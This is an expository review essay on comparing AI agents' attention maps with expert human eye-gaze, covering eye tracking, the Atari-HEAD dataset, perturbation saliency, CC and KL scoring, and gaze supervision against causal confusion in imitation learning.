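# Should an AI agent attend to what a human expert looks at, and does a match in gaze indicate a match in goals?

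## How human gaze and model attention are measured and compared

An eye tracker records where on a screen or in a scene a person is looking. Researchers have used eye trackers on people who play video games, drive, operate robots and read medical images. Some machine-learning researchers use these recordings to score how well an expert's gaze agrees with an estimate of which parts of the image drive a trained model's output. Others use them in training, adding a signal that pushes a model to respond to the regions where the expert looked. Many of these models are agents, meaning models that choose actions, such as a game player, a driving policy or a robot controller. An agent can act well in training while depending on the wrong part of the image, and then fail when the scene changes. Researchers can use expert gaze as an outside reference for which part might be the right one.

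How good a reference expert gaze is for model attention remains in dispute. It may be a useful yardstick, or a training signal worth collecting. It may also be a poor guide for a machine that has no eyes, and a match between the two may be only superficial. Each of these positions relies on comparing a heatmap of human gaze with one of model attention, and the two are produced in very different ways.

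### What an eye tracker records

People see sharply only with the fovea, a central patch of the retina that covers about 2 degrees of visual angle, roughly a thumb's width at arm's length. Detail falls off steadily outside it, so people have to move their eyes to take in a scene. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* (Higgins, Leinenger and Rayner, 2014) reports that the eyes jump about three times a second. Each jump, or saccade, lasts 20 to 50 milliseconds, and the visual system largely shuts out the view during it. The eyes gather nearly all their useful detail during fixations, the pauses between saccades, which average 200 to 300 milliseconds.

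Where viewers fixate depends on their purpose as well as on the picture. Higgins and colleagues recount a classic experiment with a painting of a man walking into a family's room. Viewers asked to judge how long the man had been away looked mostly at the faces, while those asked to judge the family's wealth spread their fixations over furniture and clothes. A gaze recording is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the viewer's task.

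Gaze is also only part of attention. Psychologists call attention overt when a person looks at what they are attending to, and covert when they attend to something without looking at it. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) describes the standard demonstration of covert attention. A participant stares at a central point while a cue marks a spot off to the side. A striped patch flashes up, and the participant reports which way the stripes run. People do worse when the patch appears away from the cued spot, even though their eyes haven't moved. In everyday viewing the two kinds of attention stay close together, and attention generally reaches the next target shortly before the eyes do. But an eye tracker still misses what a person notices from the corner of the eye or recalls from memory.

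In a fast game, the point of gaze can miss much of the information a player uses. In *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, Krauss and Yairi (2026) trained networks to predict human players' actions in 20 Atari games. When they blanked out everything more than about 6 degrees from the point of gaze, the networks lost 35 to 44 percent of their advantage over a rule that always guesses the most common action (these are medians, and games varied widely). Removing explicit gaze information while leaving the whole frame visible reduced that advantage by only 2 to 3 percent. In one Space Invaders frame, the player looks at the aliens near the top while the player's own ship sits under a shield at the bottom. The player's next move is to slide out from under the shield, but networks that received only the region around the gaze predicted an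 immediate shot.

The percentages describe what a network needs to predict a player's actions, which differs slightly from what the player saw. A player may remember something from two seconds earlier that is still visible at the edge of the current frame, which inflates the apparent share of peripheral vision. Even after a generous correction for this, what players fixate on differs from what they use.

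### From fixations to a gaze map

To compare fixations with a heatmap, researchers first convert the fixations into a heatmap. They replace each fixation with a smooth bump (a two-dimensional Gaussian), add the bumps together and scale the result so that it sums to one. The bump is usually one degree of visual angle wide. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, justify this width on the grounds that it approximates how much of the image a person has in focus and allows for the tracker's error. When there are few observers, blurring also approximates the fixations of people who weren't recorded. Researchers can choose a different width, which can change the scores substantially.

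Moving scenes force another choice, because an object that a player fixated half a second ago may now be somewhere else. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), a method for training agents with gaze, builds each frame's map using gaze from the frames before and after it. In its Atari settings, a gaze point one frame away counts 0.7 times as much as the current one, a point two frames away counts 0.49 times as much, and so on, with the bump widening slightly each time. This makes long fixations stand out on the map, while quick glances nearly vanish. The method includes future frames because the eyes often land on things that are about to matter. The resulting map therefore describes a stretch of play rather than one instant, and includes eye movements that the player had not yet made.

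### Atari-HEAD, and gaze on frames no human saw

Several studies of game-playing agents use the same dataset, *Atari-HEAD*, for which Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) recorded four people playing 20 Atari games for 117 hours. It contains about 8 million actions and 328 million usable gaze samples. The eye tracker took 1,000 readings a second and was off by 0.40 degrees on average at the end of a session. The screen spanned 44.6 by 28.5 degrees of visual angle, so the fovea covered about one four-hundredth of it at any moment.

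Zhang and colleagues recorded the dataset at an unusually slow pace. They made the game wait at every frame until the player pressed a key, and players could hold a key down to run it at 20 frames a second. Atari games normally run at 60 frames a second, and a person needs 250 to 300 milliseconds to react. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a move intended for one frame arrived 17 frames later, too late to save the ball. A learning algorithm would then pair the right action with the wrong frame. The slower pace also gave players time to look around and think. In Frostbite, a player spent 217 milliseconds and a single fixation on one simple frame, but 1,158 milliseconds and a series of eye movements on a complicated one. The recordings therefore include looks that a player at full speed would have had to skip, and gaze in real-time play may well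 differ.

Whether these players count as experts depends on the measure. They were amateurs who knew the games, and at the slowed pace their scores matched or beat the listed world records in eight of the 20. Banayeeanzade and colleagues nevertheless got weak results when they trained policies on the dataset by behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. They suggest that the play may have been suboptimal, and they instead collected their own 1,160 minutes of recordings across 15 Atari games, at 10 to 20 frames a second. The scores in the original dataset seem to conflict with that suggestion, though good play can be hard to imitate. The small number of people is probably the more serious limit. As Krauss and Yairi point out, each game has data from only one to three players, so an "expert gaze map" may record one person's habits.

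When an agent plays its own game, it makes mistakes that an expert would not and so reaches frames for which no human gaze was recorded, a problem that does not arise with photographs. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a network for each game to predict gaze. Each network takes four consecutive greyscale frames and outputs a map of where a player would probably look. On frames held back from training, the average AUC was 0.971. AUC is the chance that a map gives a higher value to a fixated spot than to an unfixated one. The correlation between predicted and recorded maps was 0.45 in Ms. Pac-Man, the game with the lowest AUC, and 0.70 in Enduro, the game with the highest.

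Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, used a network that predicts human gaze to compare Atari agents with expert players. *CR-Eyes* (2026), which presents an agent that models how people sample a game visually, uses the same method. The human gaze in these comparisons is therefore a model's prediction. The network's accuracy was measured on frames that skilled people reached, but the agents' frames come from worse play, and there is no recorded gaze for checking the predictions on them. A poor match on such a frame could be due to either the agent's attention or the network's prediction.

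### Three things called a model's attention

On the machine side the word "attention" covers at least three different quantities.

Gradient maps measure how sensitive a network's output is to tiny changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the version for image classifiers, which computes how fast the network's score for a class, such as "dog", would change if each pixel changed slightly. Pixels with a large rate of change show up bright. This takes little computation, just one backward pass through the network, but the maps tend to be noisy. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a popular remedy, Grad-CAM. It works on a late layer of the network, where each channel is a coarse grid that marks where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel to get that channel's weight, sums the weighted channels, and keeps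 only the positive values. The resulting heatmap is blurrier than a pixel-level map but usually follows objects better.

Attention weights are part of transformers, the architecture behind most current language models and many image and robot models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, such as words or patches of an image. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) defines the weights. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It multiplies one token's query with every token's key, scales the results, and passes them through a softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into positive shares that sum to one. These shares are the attention weights, and the token's new content is the average of all the values, weighted by them. A weight of 0.6 on an image patch means that the patch supplied 60 percent of the mix at one step. Later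 steps may use that mix heavily or hardly at all, so the weight alone does not give the patch's effect on the answer.

Perturbation maps measure that effect by altering the image. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) introduced the version that Guo and colleagues later used. Greydanus and colleagues had found gradient maps of game agents hard to read because a tiny change along the gradient usually turns a game frame into an unrealistic picture. Covering part of the frame with a grey square has a related fault, since the square adds its own edges and colour. They chose a local blur instead, which removes information about where things are and adds little.

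1. Give the agent the frame I and note u(I), the numbers its policy produces just before the softmax, one for each available action. The policy is the part of the agent that turns what it receives into a choice of action.
2. Pick a location (i,j) and blur the frame there. The new frame mixes the original with a blurred copy, so that the copy dominates at (i,j) and fades out over a few pixels.
3. Give the agent the altered frame and note the new numbers.
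4. Compute the saliency score S(i,j) = ½‖u(I) − u(I blurred at i,j)‖², which is half the sum of the squared differences.
5. Repeat for other locations. Scoring every fifth pixel in each direction gives a good map, which on an 80-by-80 frame means 256 locations instead of 6,400.
6. Enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the frame. For comparison with gaze, Guo and colleagues also divide every score by the total, so that the map sums to one.

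Suppose an agent can move left, move right or stay, and its outputs for a frame are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. Blurring the ball changes them to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The differences are 1.2, −0.4 and 0, and the score is half the sum of their squares, ½(1.44 + 0.16) = 0.80. Blurring the points counter changes only the first output, from 2.0 to 1.9, for a score of 0.005, so this agent depends far more on the ball than on the counter.

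The formula squares the changes in the agent's outputs, which removes their direction, so the map does not show whether the ball made the agent more or less inclined to go left. Dividing by the total removes the overall size, so an agent that reacts strongly to everything can have the same map as one that barely reacts. Greydanus and colleagues used outputs before the softmax because they gave sharper maps, but these outputs can change without changing the action probabilities. If a blur raises all three outputs by 1, the score is 1.5, yet the probabilities of the three actions stay the same. Researchers also dispute whether saliency maps explain an agent's behaviour at all.

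### Scoring the match

A gaze match is a number that measures how closely a human gaze map Q and a model attention map P agree, where each map sums to one. Guo and colleagues use two such measures.

Pearson's correlation coefficient (CC) is the covariance of the human gaze map and the model's attention map divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. CC is symmetric, so it drops just as much when the model's attention is high in a region the human didn't look at as when it is low in a region the human did look at.

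Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, adds up one term for each location:

KL = Σ Q · ln(Q / P)

Here 0 means identical maps and larger means worse. The multiplier Q in front makes the measure lopsided. Where the human looked often, Q is large, and a small P makes the ratio large as well, so neglect is expensive. Where the human hardly looked, Q is close to zero and the term stays small whatever the model does. Extra attention elsewhere costs something only because the map has to sum to one, so that a share spent on the background comes out of the share for the ball. (Saliency researchers have given the name KL to at least one other calculation, as *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) points out, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.)

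Guo and colleagues chose KL to account for covert attention, in which an expert keeps track of something without looking at it. An agent that relies on that thing has made no mistake. They treat a fixation as sufficient but not necessary evidence that a feature matters. "Sufficient" is too strong, because experts can also look at distractions, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede.

A frame of Breakout with just four regions shows how the two scores behave.

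| Region | Human | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Paddle | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Score | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Background | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| KL (lower is closer) | | 0.29 | 1.54 |
| CC (higher is closer) | | 0.62 | −0.14 |

Agent A depends on the ball and the paddle, but also on the points display, which the human barely glanced at. The ball contributes 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.40) = 0.39 to its KL, the paddle and background contribute nothing, and the display contributes 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.35) = −0.10, for a total of 0.29. The penalty therefore comes entirely from agent A's smaller share on the ball, even though its share on the display is seven times the human's. Agent B's share on the ball is only 0.05, which contributes 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.05) = 1.85. Its heavy weight on the paddle brings the total down only to 1.54.

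CC first subtracts the average share, 0.25, from every entry. The human map becomes 0.45, −0.05, −0.20, −0.20 and agent A's becomes 0.15, −0.05, 0.10, −0.20. Multiplying the paired entries and adding the products gives 0.09, and dividing by √(0.285 × 0.075) gives 0.62. With CC, the points display directly lowers agent A's score, because its pair contributes −0.02 to the sum.

The example leaves out a small constant that researchers add to keep KL finite when P is zero. This constant can change KL a lot on real maps. If agent B moved its last 0.05 from the ball to the points display, the same map would have a KL of about 25 with the constant that Guo and colleagues use (2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶) and about 16 with the one Zhang and colleagues used to train their gaze predictor (10⁻¹⁰).

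CC and KL scores don't mean much without a baseline. Bylinskii and colleagues computed several baselines on 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people. One person's fixations predicted everyone else's with a CC of 0.53. A blob in the middle of the picture, drawn with no knowledge of its content, reached 0.38 because people tend to look near the centre of photographs. A uniform grey map scored 0. On KL, where lower is better, the blob scored 1.24, the uniform map 2.09 and the single human observer 6.19. The human scored worst because one person leaves much of a picture unfixated, and the KL penalty is large wherever somebody else looked there. A good KL can therefore reflect a map that is merely spread out. Games have their own layouts, so these values do not carry over directly, but an agent's CC of 0.4 is hard to interpret without scoring a central blob on the same frames.

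### What a match could be evidence for

Suppose agent A's CC climbs from 0.62 to 0.90 after further training. One question is whether agents whose attention maps look more like an expert's also play better. Comparing many agents, or stages of one agent's training, can answer that without intervening on gaze.

Testing whether training a model to match human gaze helps requires comparing how two versions of the same model act, one trained with gaze supervision and one without, preferably in scenes that differ from the training data. A higher match after training on gaze shows only that the model learned to match gaze.

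Goals are harder to infer. An agent that tries to hit the ball and one that tries to dodge it both depend on where the ball is, so the squared score in the perturbation formula would give them much the same map. Inferring an agent's goal from a match therefore requires evidence from situations in which the two goals lead to different actions.

A supervisor who sees an agent's attention heatmap settle on the ball may trust the agent more, but may not be any better at predicting when it will fail. Both effects depend on the supervisor as much as on the heatmap, so measuring them requires experiments on people.

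## The case for expert gaze as a yardstick

The case for measuring an agent against an expert's gaze has two premises: experts look mostly at what matters for a task, and an agent that learns the task comes to depend on the same things. If both are true, the agent's attention should match the expert's gaze more closely as it learns, and a low match should point to something it hasn't learned.

### Where experts look

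Psychologists have tested the first premise by comparing the eye movements of experts and novices. Most of their studies are small, with about a dozen people in each group. *Expertise Differences in the Comprehension of Visualizations* (Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö, 2011) therefore pooled 65 publications, covering 819 experts and 893 novices in sport, medicine, transport and a few other fields. It expressed each difference between the groups as a correlation between being an expert and the quantity measured.

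Experts made about as many fixations as novices overall (r = −0.04), but more on areas relevant to the task (r = 0.53) and fewer on redundant areas (r = −0.31). They also reached the relevant areas sooner. Gaze would have to differ in this way to serve as a yardstick, but the evidence is limited. Only eight of the pooled datasets, with 185 people, counted fixations on relevant areas, and only three, with 65 people, counted those on redundant areas. Researchers also had to decide beforehand which areas were relevant, which is easier for an X-ray with a known tumour than for a frame of a video game.

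Brams (2019), a later review, lists three features that researchers have proposed for expert gaze: efficient search, selective attention and a wider visual span. The wider span is a problem for using gaze as a yardstick, because an expert's gaze may leave out more of what the expert uses than a novice's gaze does. Gegenfurtner and colleagues found that experts make longer jumps between fixations and interpreted this as a sign that experts pick up more from outside the fovea. They cite chess grandmasters who can locate the pieces giving check without moving their eyes.

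Experts' advantage also varies by task. *Eyes on the Road* (2026) compared experienced and novice riders of motorized two-wheelers in Indian city traffic. Experience explained less of the variation than whether the researchers counted only the exact point of gaze or all of central vision. In music reading, *A meta-analysis on the effect of expertise on eye movements during music* pooled 12 studies and found clearly shorter fixations in experts, but had too little data to settle the other measures.

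A yardstick should also give similar readings whichever expert supplies it, and radiologists seem to meet this condition. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) reports that the similarity between different radiologists' attention maps averaged above 90 percent. The paper uses cosine similarity, which, unlike CC, does not first subtract each map's average. Two radiologists who both look mostly at the middle of the chest will therefore score high even if they differ in the details.

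### Attention over the course of training

Guo and colleagues ran the original test of the second premise on six Atari games: Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Montezuma's Revenge, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. Across all their experiments, they trained 540 agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely in small steps. For each game, they took 100 frames from a trained agent's play. They then took copies of the agents saved at ten points in training, made perturbation maps of those frames for each copy, and compared the maps with the gaze their network predicted for an expert.

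Each agent map was an average over five agents that differed only in their random starting point. Maps from pairs of these agents had an average CC of 0.924, so the starting point had little effect on the maps.

Over training, the average CC with expert gaze rose from 0.170 to 0.320. In Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, the agents gradually came to depend on the chicken. About half of the final match was there before the agents had learned anything, because a network with random weights already responds to contrast, which tends to occur at objects, and people look at objects. The final CC is still far below the agreement among the agents themselves.

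More importantly, agents tended to score higher when their attention matched human gaze more closely. Across the ten checkpoints, the correlation between match and score averaged 0.813 when Guo and colleagues measured the match with CC and 0.790 when they used KL, with its sign reversed so that higher means closer. They repeated the analysis with two maps made without human gaze data. One marks whatever moved since the previous frame, and the other marks whatever stands out in colour, brightness or edge orientation. Agreement with the motion map correlated with score at only 0.404 (CC) and 0.251 (KL). For the conspicuousness map, the values were −0.258 and −0.688, so as the agents improved, their attention tended to move away from things that merely stand out. Guo and colleagues conclude that image features drive an agent's attention early on and that reward reshapes it later.

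The averages cover five games. They exclude Montezuma's Revenge because its agents never scored a point, and a correlation can't be calculated with a constant score. Results for the individual games are less consistent. In the table below, the first four columns show the correlation with score across the ten checkpoints, and the last shows the correlation across agents trained with other algorithms.

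| Game | Expert gaze (CC) | Motion (CC) | Conspicuousness (CC) | Recorded fixations (recall) | Other algorithms (CC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.66 | 0.64 | −0.66 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.77 | −0.08 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Frostbite | 0.79 | −0.09 | 0.69 | −0.46 | 0.30 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.91 | 0.82 | −0.59 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Seaquest | 0.82 | −0.12 | −0.65 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

By CC, agreement with a plain motion map predicts the score nearly as well as agreement with an expert in Breakout, Freeway and Ms. Pac-Man, and the conspicuousness map comes close in Frostbite. Gaps of about 0.1 mean little with only ten checkpoints per game, so expert gaze clearly beats both substitutes only in Seaquest. By KL, expert gaze is also well ahead in Freeway and Frostbite. The best argument for paying for an eye tracker is probably that expert gaze works in all five games, while neither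 substitute does.

The human maps in this analysis are predictions, so Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis on frames from human play, using recorded eye-tracker fixations. Here they measured recall, the share of fixated pixels on which the agent's map was higher than a uniform map would be. The relation held up well in Freeway, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest and was weaker in Breakout. In Frostbite it disappeared. Recall fell as the score rose, KL improved slightly, and neither trend was statistically significant. Guo and colleagues say that the recorded fixations leave their main conclusions unchanged, which is fair for four of the five games.

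### Does the match track learning or only time?

Correlations over checkpoints can't fully support Guo and colleagues' claim that small changes in the match are "reliable predictors of performance change". Scores and the match both rise during training, so they would correlate strongly over ten checkpoints even if they were unrelated, just as scores would correlate with training time.

In Montezuma's Revenge too, the agents' match with expert gaze rose over training, but their score stayed at zero. A defender of the yardstick could say that the match reflected real progress that the score didn't, since the agents had come to depend on the enemy at the bottom of the screen, where a person would look. A sceptic could say that the agents were no better at the game. The data fit both readings, and to decide between them, someone would have to show that the agents with a higher match went on to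 learn the game faster.

Comparing trained agents from different algorithms gives better evidence than comparing checkpoints, because all the agents have finished training. This removes some of the effect of time. Guo and colleagues took 24 trained models for each game from six other algorithms, four using reinforcement learning and two using evolutionary methods. The correlation between match and score averaged 0.631 over the five games, from 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man down to a statistically insignificant 0.30 in Frostbite. But each algorithm supplied only a few models, and models from the same algorithm tend to be similar, so the evidence for each game is closer to six independent cases than 24.

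### Changing how far ahead an agent plans

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues changed the agents' attention by changing what they were trained to value. They trained agents with discount factors from 0.1 to 0.9999. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ sets how much future reward counts, so a point that arrives t steps from now is worth γ^t points today. A point 100 steps away is worth about 0.00003 points when γ is 0.9, 0.37 at the usual setting of 0.99, and 0.99 at 0.9999.

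Averaged over the games, both the match and the score were highest at 0.9. In Breakout, agents trained at 0.9 depended mainly on the ball, those at 0.99 depended on both the ball and the display of remaining lives, and those at 0.9999 depended on the display, which has no bearing on the game's end until much later. In Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine, agents at 0.9 responded to an enemy closing in from the left, while those with longer horizons responded to the oxygen gauge at the bottom. The 0.9 agents scored 15 percent more than the default agents in Seaquest and 18 percent more in Ms. Pac-Man.

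Training time can't explain this result, since even the agents with a discount factor of 0.9999 had stopped improving by 200 million samples. But the discount factor could have affected attention and score separately. Within individual games, the best gaze match and the best score also tended to occur at different discount factors. In Seaquest the match was highest at 0.5, where the agent almost ignores future rewards. In most games the default of 0.99 gave the best score, even where a lower value gave a better match.

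Part of the drop in match at long horizons may come from using an eye tracker to measure attention. Guo and colleagues point out that people remember things like the number of remaining lives and rarely check them. An agent that depends on the display for these may be using the same information as the player, but its match will still fall.

### Sorting an agent's mistakes

The most practical use Guo and colleagues propose is diagnosing an agent's mistakes. An agent can lose a life because it missed something important, which they call "bad perception", or because it registered the danger but chose the wrong action, which they call "bad policy". In one Breakout frame, the human map was concentrated on the ball, but the agent's map put little weight there. In another, both maps highlighted the ball, but the agent missed it even though it could still have been saved. A developer might respond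 to bad perception by changing how the agent learns to see, and to bad policy by giving it more practice at acting.

To see which kind was more common, Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life and compared them with ordinary frames. They left out Freeway, where the agents played almost perfectly. The match fell before a lost life in Montezuma's Revenge. In one frame, the agent depended on the foot of a ladder when it should have been dealing with an enemy. The match rose in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. The Ms. Pac-Man agent depended on Pac-Man and the approaching ghost, as a person would, but still ran into the ghost. The Seaquest agent depended on the empty oxygen gauge but did not surface to refill it.

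The Montezuma's Revenge result is plausible, but the gaze predictor was least accurate on that game. Its predictions had a CC of 0.447 with recorded gaze, compared with an average of 0.562 across the six games. Prediction error may therefore explain some of the fall.

A rise in match before a death may have a simpler explanation than bad policy. When a ghost is right next to Pac-Man, it is the one obvious thing on the screen, and almost any competent player or agent will respond to it. The match would then rise in every dangerous frame, including those the agent survives. Guo and colleagues could not rule this out because they compared deaths with ordinary frames. Comparing deaths with narrow escapes would rule it out.

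The way they made their maps also limits the diagnosis. Huber, Limmer and André (*Benchmarking perturbation-based saliency maps for explaining Atari agents*, 2022) tested the same blurring method on agents trained with deep Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. They replaced an agent's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer, and found that randomizing that layer changed the map very little. The output layer turns what the network has extracted from the frame into a value for each action, so an agent with a scrambled output layer would choose badly and keep nearly the same map. If PPO agents behave the same way, which Huber and colleagues did not test, a match measured like this mainly reflects perception. That suits the first half of the diagnosis, but it makes "bad policy" a conclusion by elimination, because the map contains little information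 about how the agent decides.

Guo and colleagues ran a similar comparison on late stages of the games that only the human players had reached. The match fell in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, where these stages contain objects the agents had never seen. In one Frostbite frame, the human map centred on a new polar bear. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human map marked a new fire beacon, while the agent relied on a familiar skull. The match rose in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, where the late stages have more and faster versions of the same objects. In Breakout, it fell on CC and hardly changed on KL, perhaps because the bricks were in unfamiliar arrangements while the ball and paddle looked the same. These results make a good case for gaze as a warning sign, because a developer who knew only that an agent had stalled could use such a comparison to find the object it was ignoring.

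Guo and colleagues accept the criticism that saliency maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it. They recommend treating a mismatch with human gaze as a hypothesis to test, for example by removing or moving the neglected object and watching what the agent does. They add that people may play for rewards that the game's points don't capture, such as curiosity, and that these could also direct their gaze.

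### Other comparisons

The closest thing to a replication of the link between decisions and gaze is a study of monkeys. Lin, Li and Yang (2024), in *Self-Attention in Transformer Networks Explains Monkeys' Gaze Pattern in Pac-Man Game*, trained a small transformer to predict which way two monkeys would turn at junctions in a simplified Pac-Man. The network received the contents of the maze but no gaze data. It predicted 88 percent of the turns, and its attention weights, combined across layers, were highest on the parts of the maze closest to where the monkeys were looking. In one case, both the monkey's gaze and the network's attention went past the nearest branches to a distant ghost that the monkey was about to hunt. The network's attention also predicted the monkeys' gaze better than the tiles that ten people marked as important to the monkeys' decisions did.

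Learning to predict the monkeys' choices was thus enough to give the network attention like theirs, which supports the second premise. But an agent that learns from points alone, rather than by copying choices, may find a different way to play, and its attention would then be less likely to resemble anyone's gaze.

Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, compared human players with agents that outscore people on average. They trained one network to hide as much of each game frame as possible while a second network could still predict the player's next action. The regions left visible are roughly what the decision depends on. They then measured how much predicted gaze fell inside these regions in six Atari games. A random region would score 1.0, while the agents' regions scored 2.49 and the human players' regions scored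 3.26.

The human figure is a sensible upper limit for the yardstick, because no agent can reasonably be expected to match human gaze better than human decisions do. On this scale the agents got about two-thirds of the way from chance to the human level, which is more encouraging than a CC of 0.320. Krauss and Yairi also trained new agents on only the 16 percent of each frame where gaze was most likely, and these agents played poorly in all six games. Agents restricted to the same amount of the frame, chosen by the decision maps, did about as well as unrestricted ones. Krauss and Yairi acknowledge that removing the rest of the frame is a harsh way to use gaze, but the contrast suggests that a gaze map leaves out much of what an agent needs to play well.

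Evidence against a general link between gaze match and score predates the work of Guo and colleagues. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) built attention modules into PPO agents and compared the resulting maps with recorded human fixations in five games. The maps generally matched better than chance, and no design was a clear winner. Of the five designs with both scores and gaze results, one had the highest score in every game but the closest match, measured by the average map value at fixated points, only in Enduro. In Breakout its match was the worst of the five. Some of these designs produce much blurrier maps than others, which affects the match regardless of what an agent has learned, so comparisons within one design, like those of Guo and colleagues, are a fairer test of the yardstick. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human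 Gaze* (2026) also found that a closer match did not by itself improve performance in newer models that answer questions about images.

In *CR-Eyes*, the latest Atari comparison, the agent sees only one patch of the screen at a time, on a five-by-five grid, and learns both where to look and how to play. It trained on Asterix, H.E.R.O. and Seaquest and could pause the game, as the people in the Atari-HEAD recordings could. A map of where the agent looked over the early part of a game closely resembled the human map, but the order of its looks did not match the human order. In one Asterix sequence, the agent kept looking at an empty area on the right while the player's character was in the top left corner. It also played far worse than the recorded players, scoring 68 points in Seaquest against their best of 64,710. *CR-Eyes* concludes that saliency maps alone are not enough to measure how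 an agent samples a scene.

Their result is a serious reason to distrust maps that pool a whole episode, since an agent can look at all the right places at the wrong times. It is less of a problem for Guo and colleagues, who compared maps frame by frame and would have caught an agent looking at an empty area while its character was elsewhere.

Most of this evidence also comes from agents that were still worse than the experts they were compared with, but in some games agents now do better. *CR-Eyes* lists scores of 356,584 in Seaquest and 441,763 in Asterix for Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of the game and plans with it. Both scores are several times the recorded players' best 15-minute results. For a weak agent, a rising gaze match can be a sign that it is catching up with the expert. Once an agent plays better than the expert, a falling match could mean that it has lost track of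 something important or that it has found something the expert never used.

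## The case for training agents on expert gaze

Gaze recordings can be used to evaluate an agent, but supporters of gaze supervision want to use them earlier, to train the agent as it learns from an expert's demonstrations. They argue that a list of actions captures little of an expert's skill. As Zhang and colleagues put it, an agent that copies actions learns what the expert did but not why. Gaze shows which evidence the expert was gathering at the time, which narrows down the possible reasons.

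Gaze should help most when a frame contains several things a player could be responding to, and Zhang and colleagues found roughly this. They trained networks to predict the actions of the Atari-HEAD players, with and without a map of predicted gaze. The map raised accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points across the 20 games. In Name This Game, which shows many relevant objects at once, accuracy rose from 55 to 75 percent. In Freeway, accuracy was already 96 percent without the map and barely changed.

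Supporters also consider gaze data to take little extra effort to collect, because experts produce it anyway while they demonstrate a task. Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents* that some vehicles that collect driving data already have sensors facing the driver.

### Causal confusion

Supporters mainly hope that gaze will prevent causal confusion, in which an agent relies on a feature that predicts the expert's action in the training data but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking so well, the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until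 the car brakes, so nothing prompts the network to brake. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on the pedestrian ahead instead, and it drives well.

Testing the first network on demonstrations it hasn't seen would not expose the fault, because the light and the braking occur together in those as well. They stop occurring together only when the agent's own actions start to determine what it sees, which is a form of distribution shift. De Haan and colleagues propose reasoning about interventions. If someone switched the light on or off by hand, the expert would brake as before, so the light is not a cause of the braking. An agent that depends only on the causes of the expert's actions would also be unaffected by the switch.

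De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced causal confusion by printing the player's previous action as a small number on each frame of three Atari games. Players often repeat an action for many frames, so the number predicts the next action well. In Pong, networks that received the number predicted held-out expert actions better than networks that didn't, but scored lower when they played. The same pattern occurs in driving. In results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from another study, a network given the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than it did without the path, but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

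Ordinary games also contain such traps. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) trained some Pong agents on normal frames and others on frames with the scoreboard covered. The first group played poorly whether or not the scoreboard was covered in the test, while the second played well in both cases. The first group had apparently been using the score to predict the expert's moves.

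De Haan and colleagues' solution is to experiment. They train one network that can act on any subset of its input features, then find the right subset by asking the expert about frames where candidate subsets lead to different actions, or by letting the network act on different candidates and comparing the rewards. With n features there are 2^n subsets. Biswas and colleagues object that this is too many for driving images, and that questioning experts or trying out policies during training often requires too many resources. Gaze might provide similar information without the experiments, because a driver who watches the pedestrian and ignores the dashboard light has in effect shown which one is causing the driver's actions.

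Other remedies don't use gaze. The most important one for comparison is OREO, which Park and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It groups parts of an image that look alike, such as all the pieces of a scoreboard, and hides groups at random during training so that the agent can't depend on any one of them. In 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, OREO raised the mean score from 73 to 106, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100. The median rose less, from 44 to 51. For driving, *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several more remedies, such as randomly removing the car's past motion from the input, but still calls causal confusion a persistent challenge.

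### Ways of adding gaze to a policy

Some methods give the agent a gaze map as part of its input. Attention-guided imitation learning (AGIL) uses a network with two branches. One receives the game frame, and the other receives the frame multiplied by a predicted gaze map, which darkens everything a person would probably not look at. The network averages the outputs of the two branches to choose an action. ViSaRL adds the map to the image as a fourth channel, alongside the three colour channels. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (2020) adds a gate that can switch the map off when it isn't useful.

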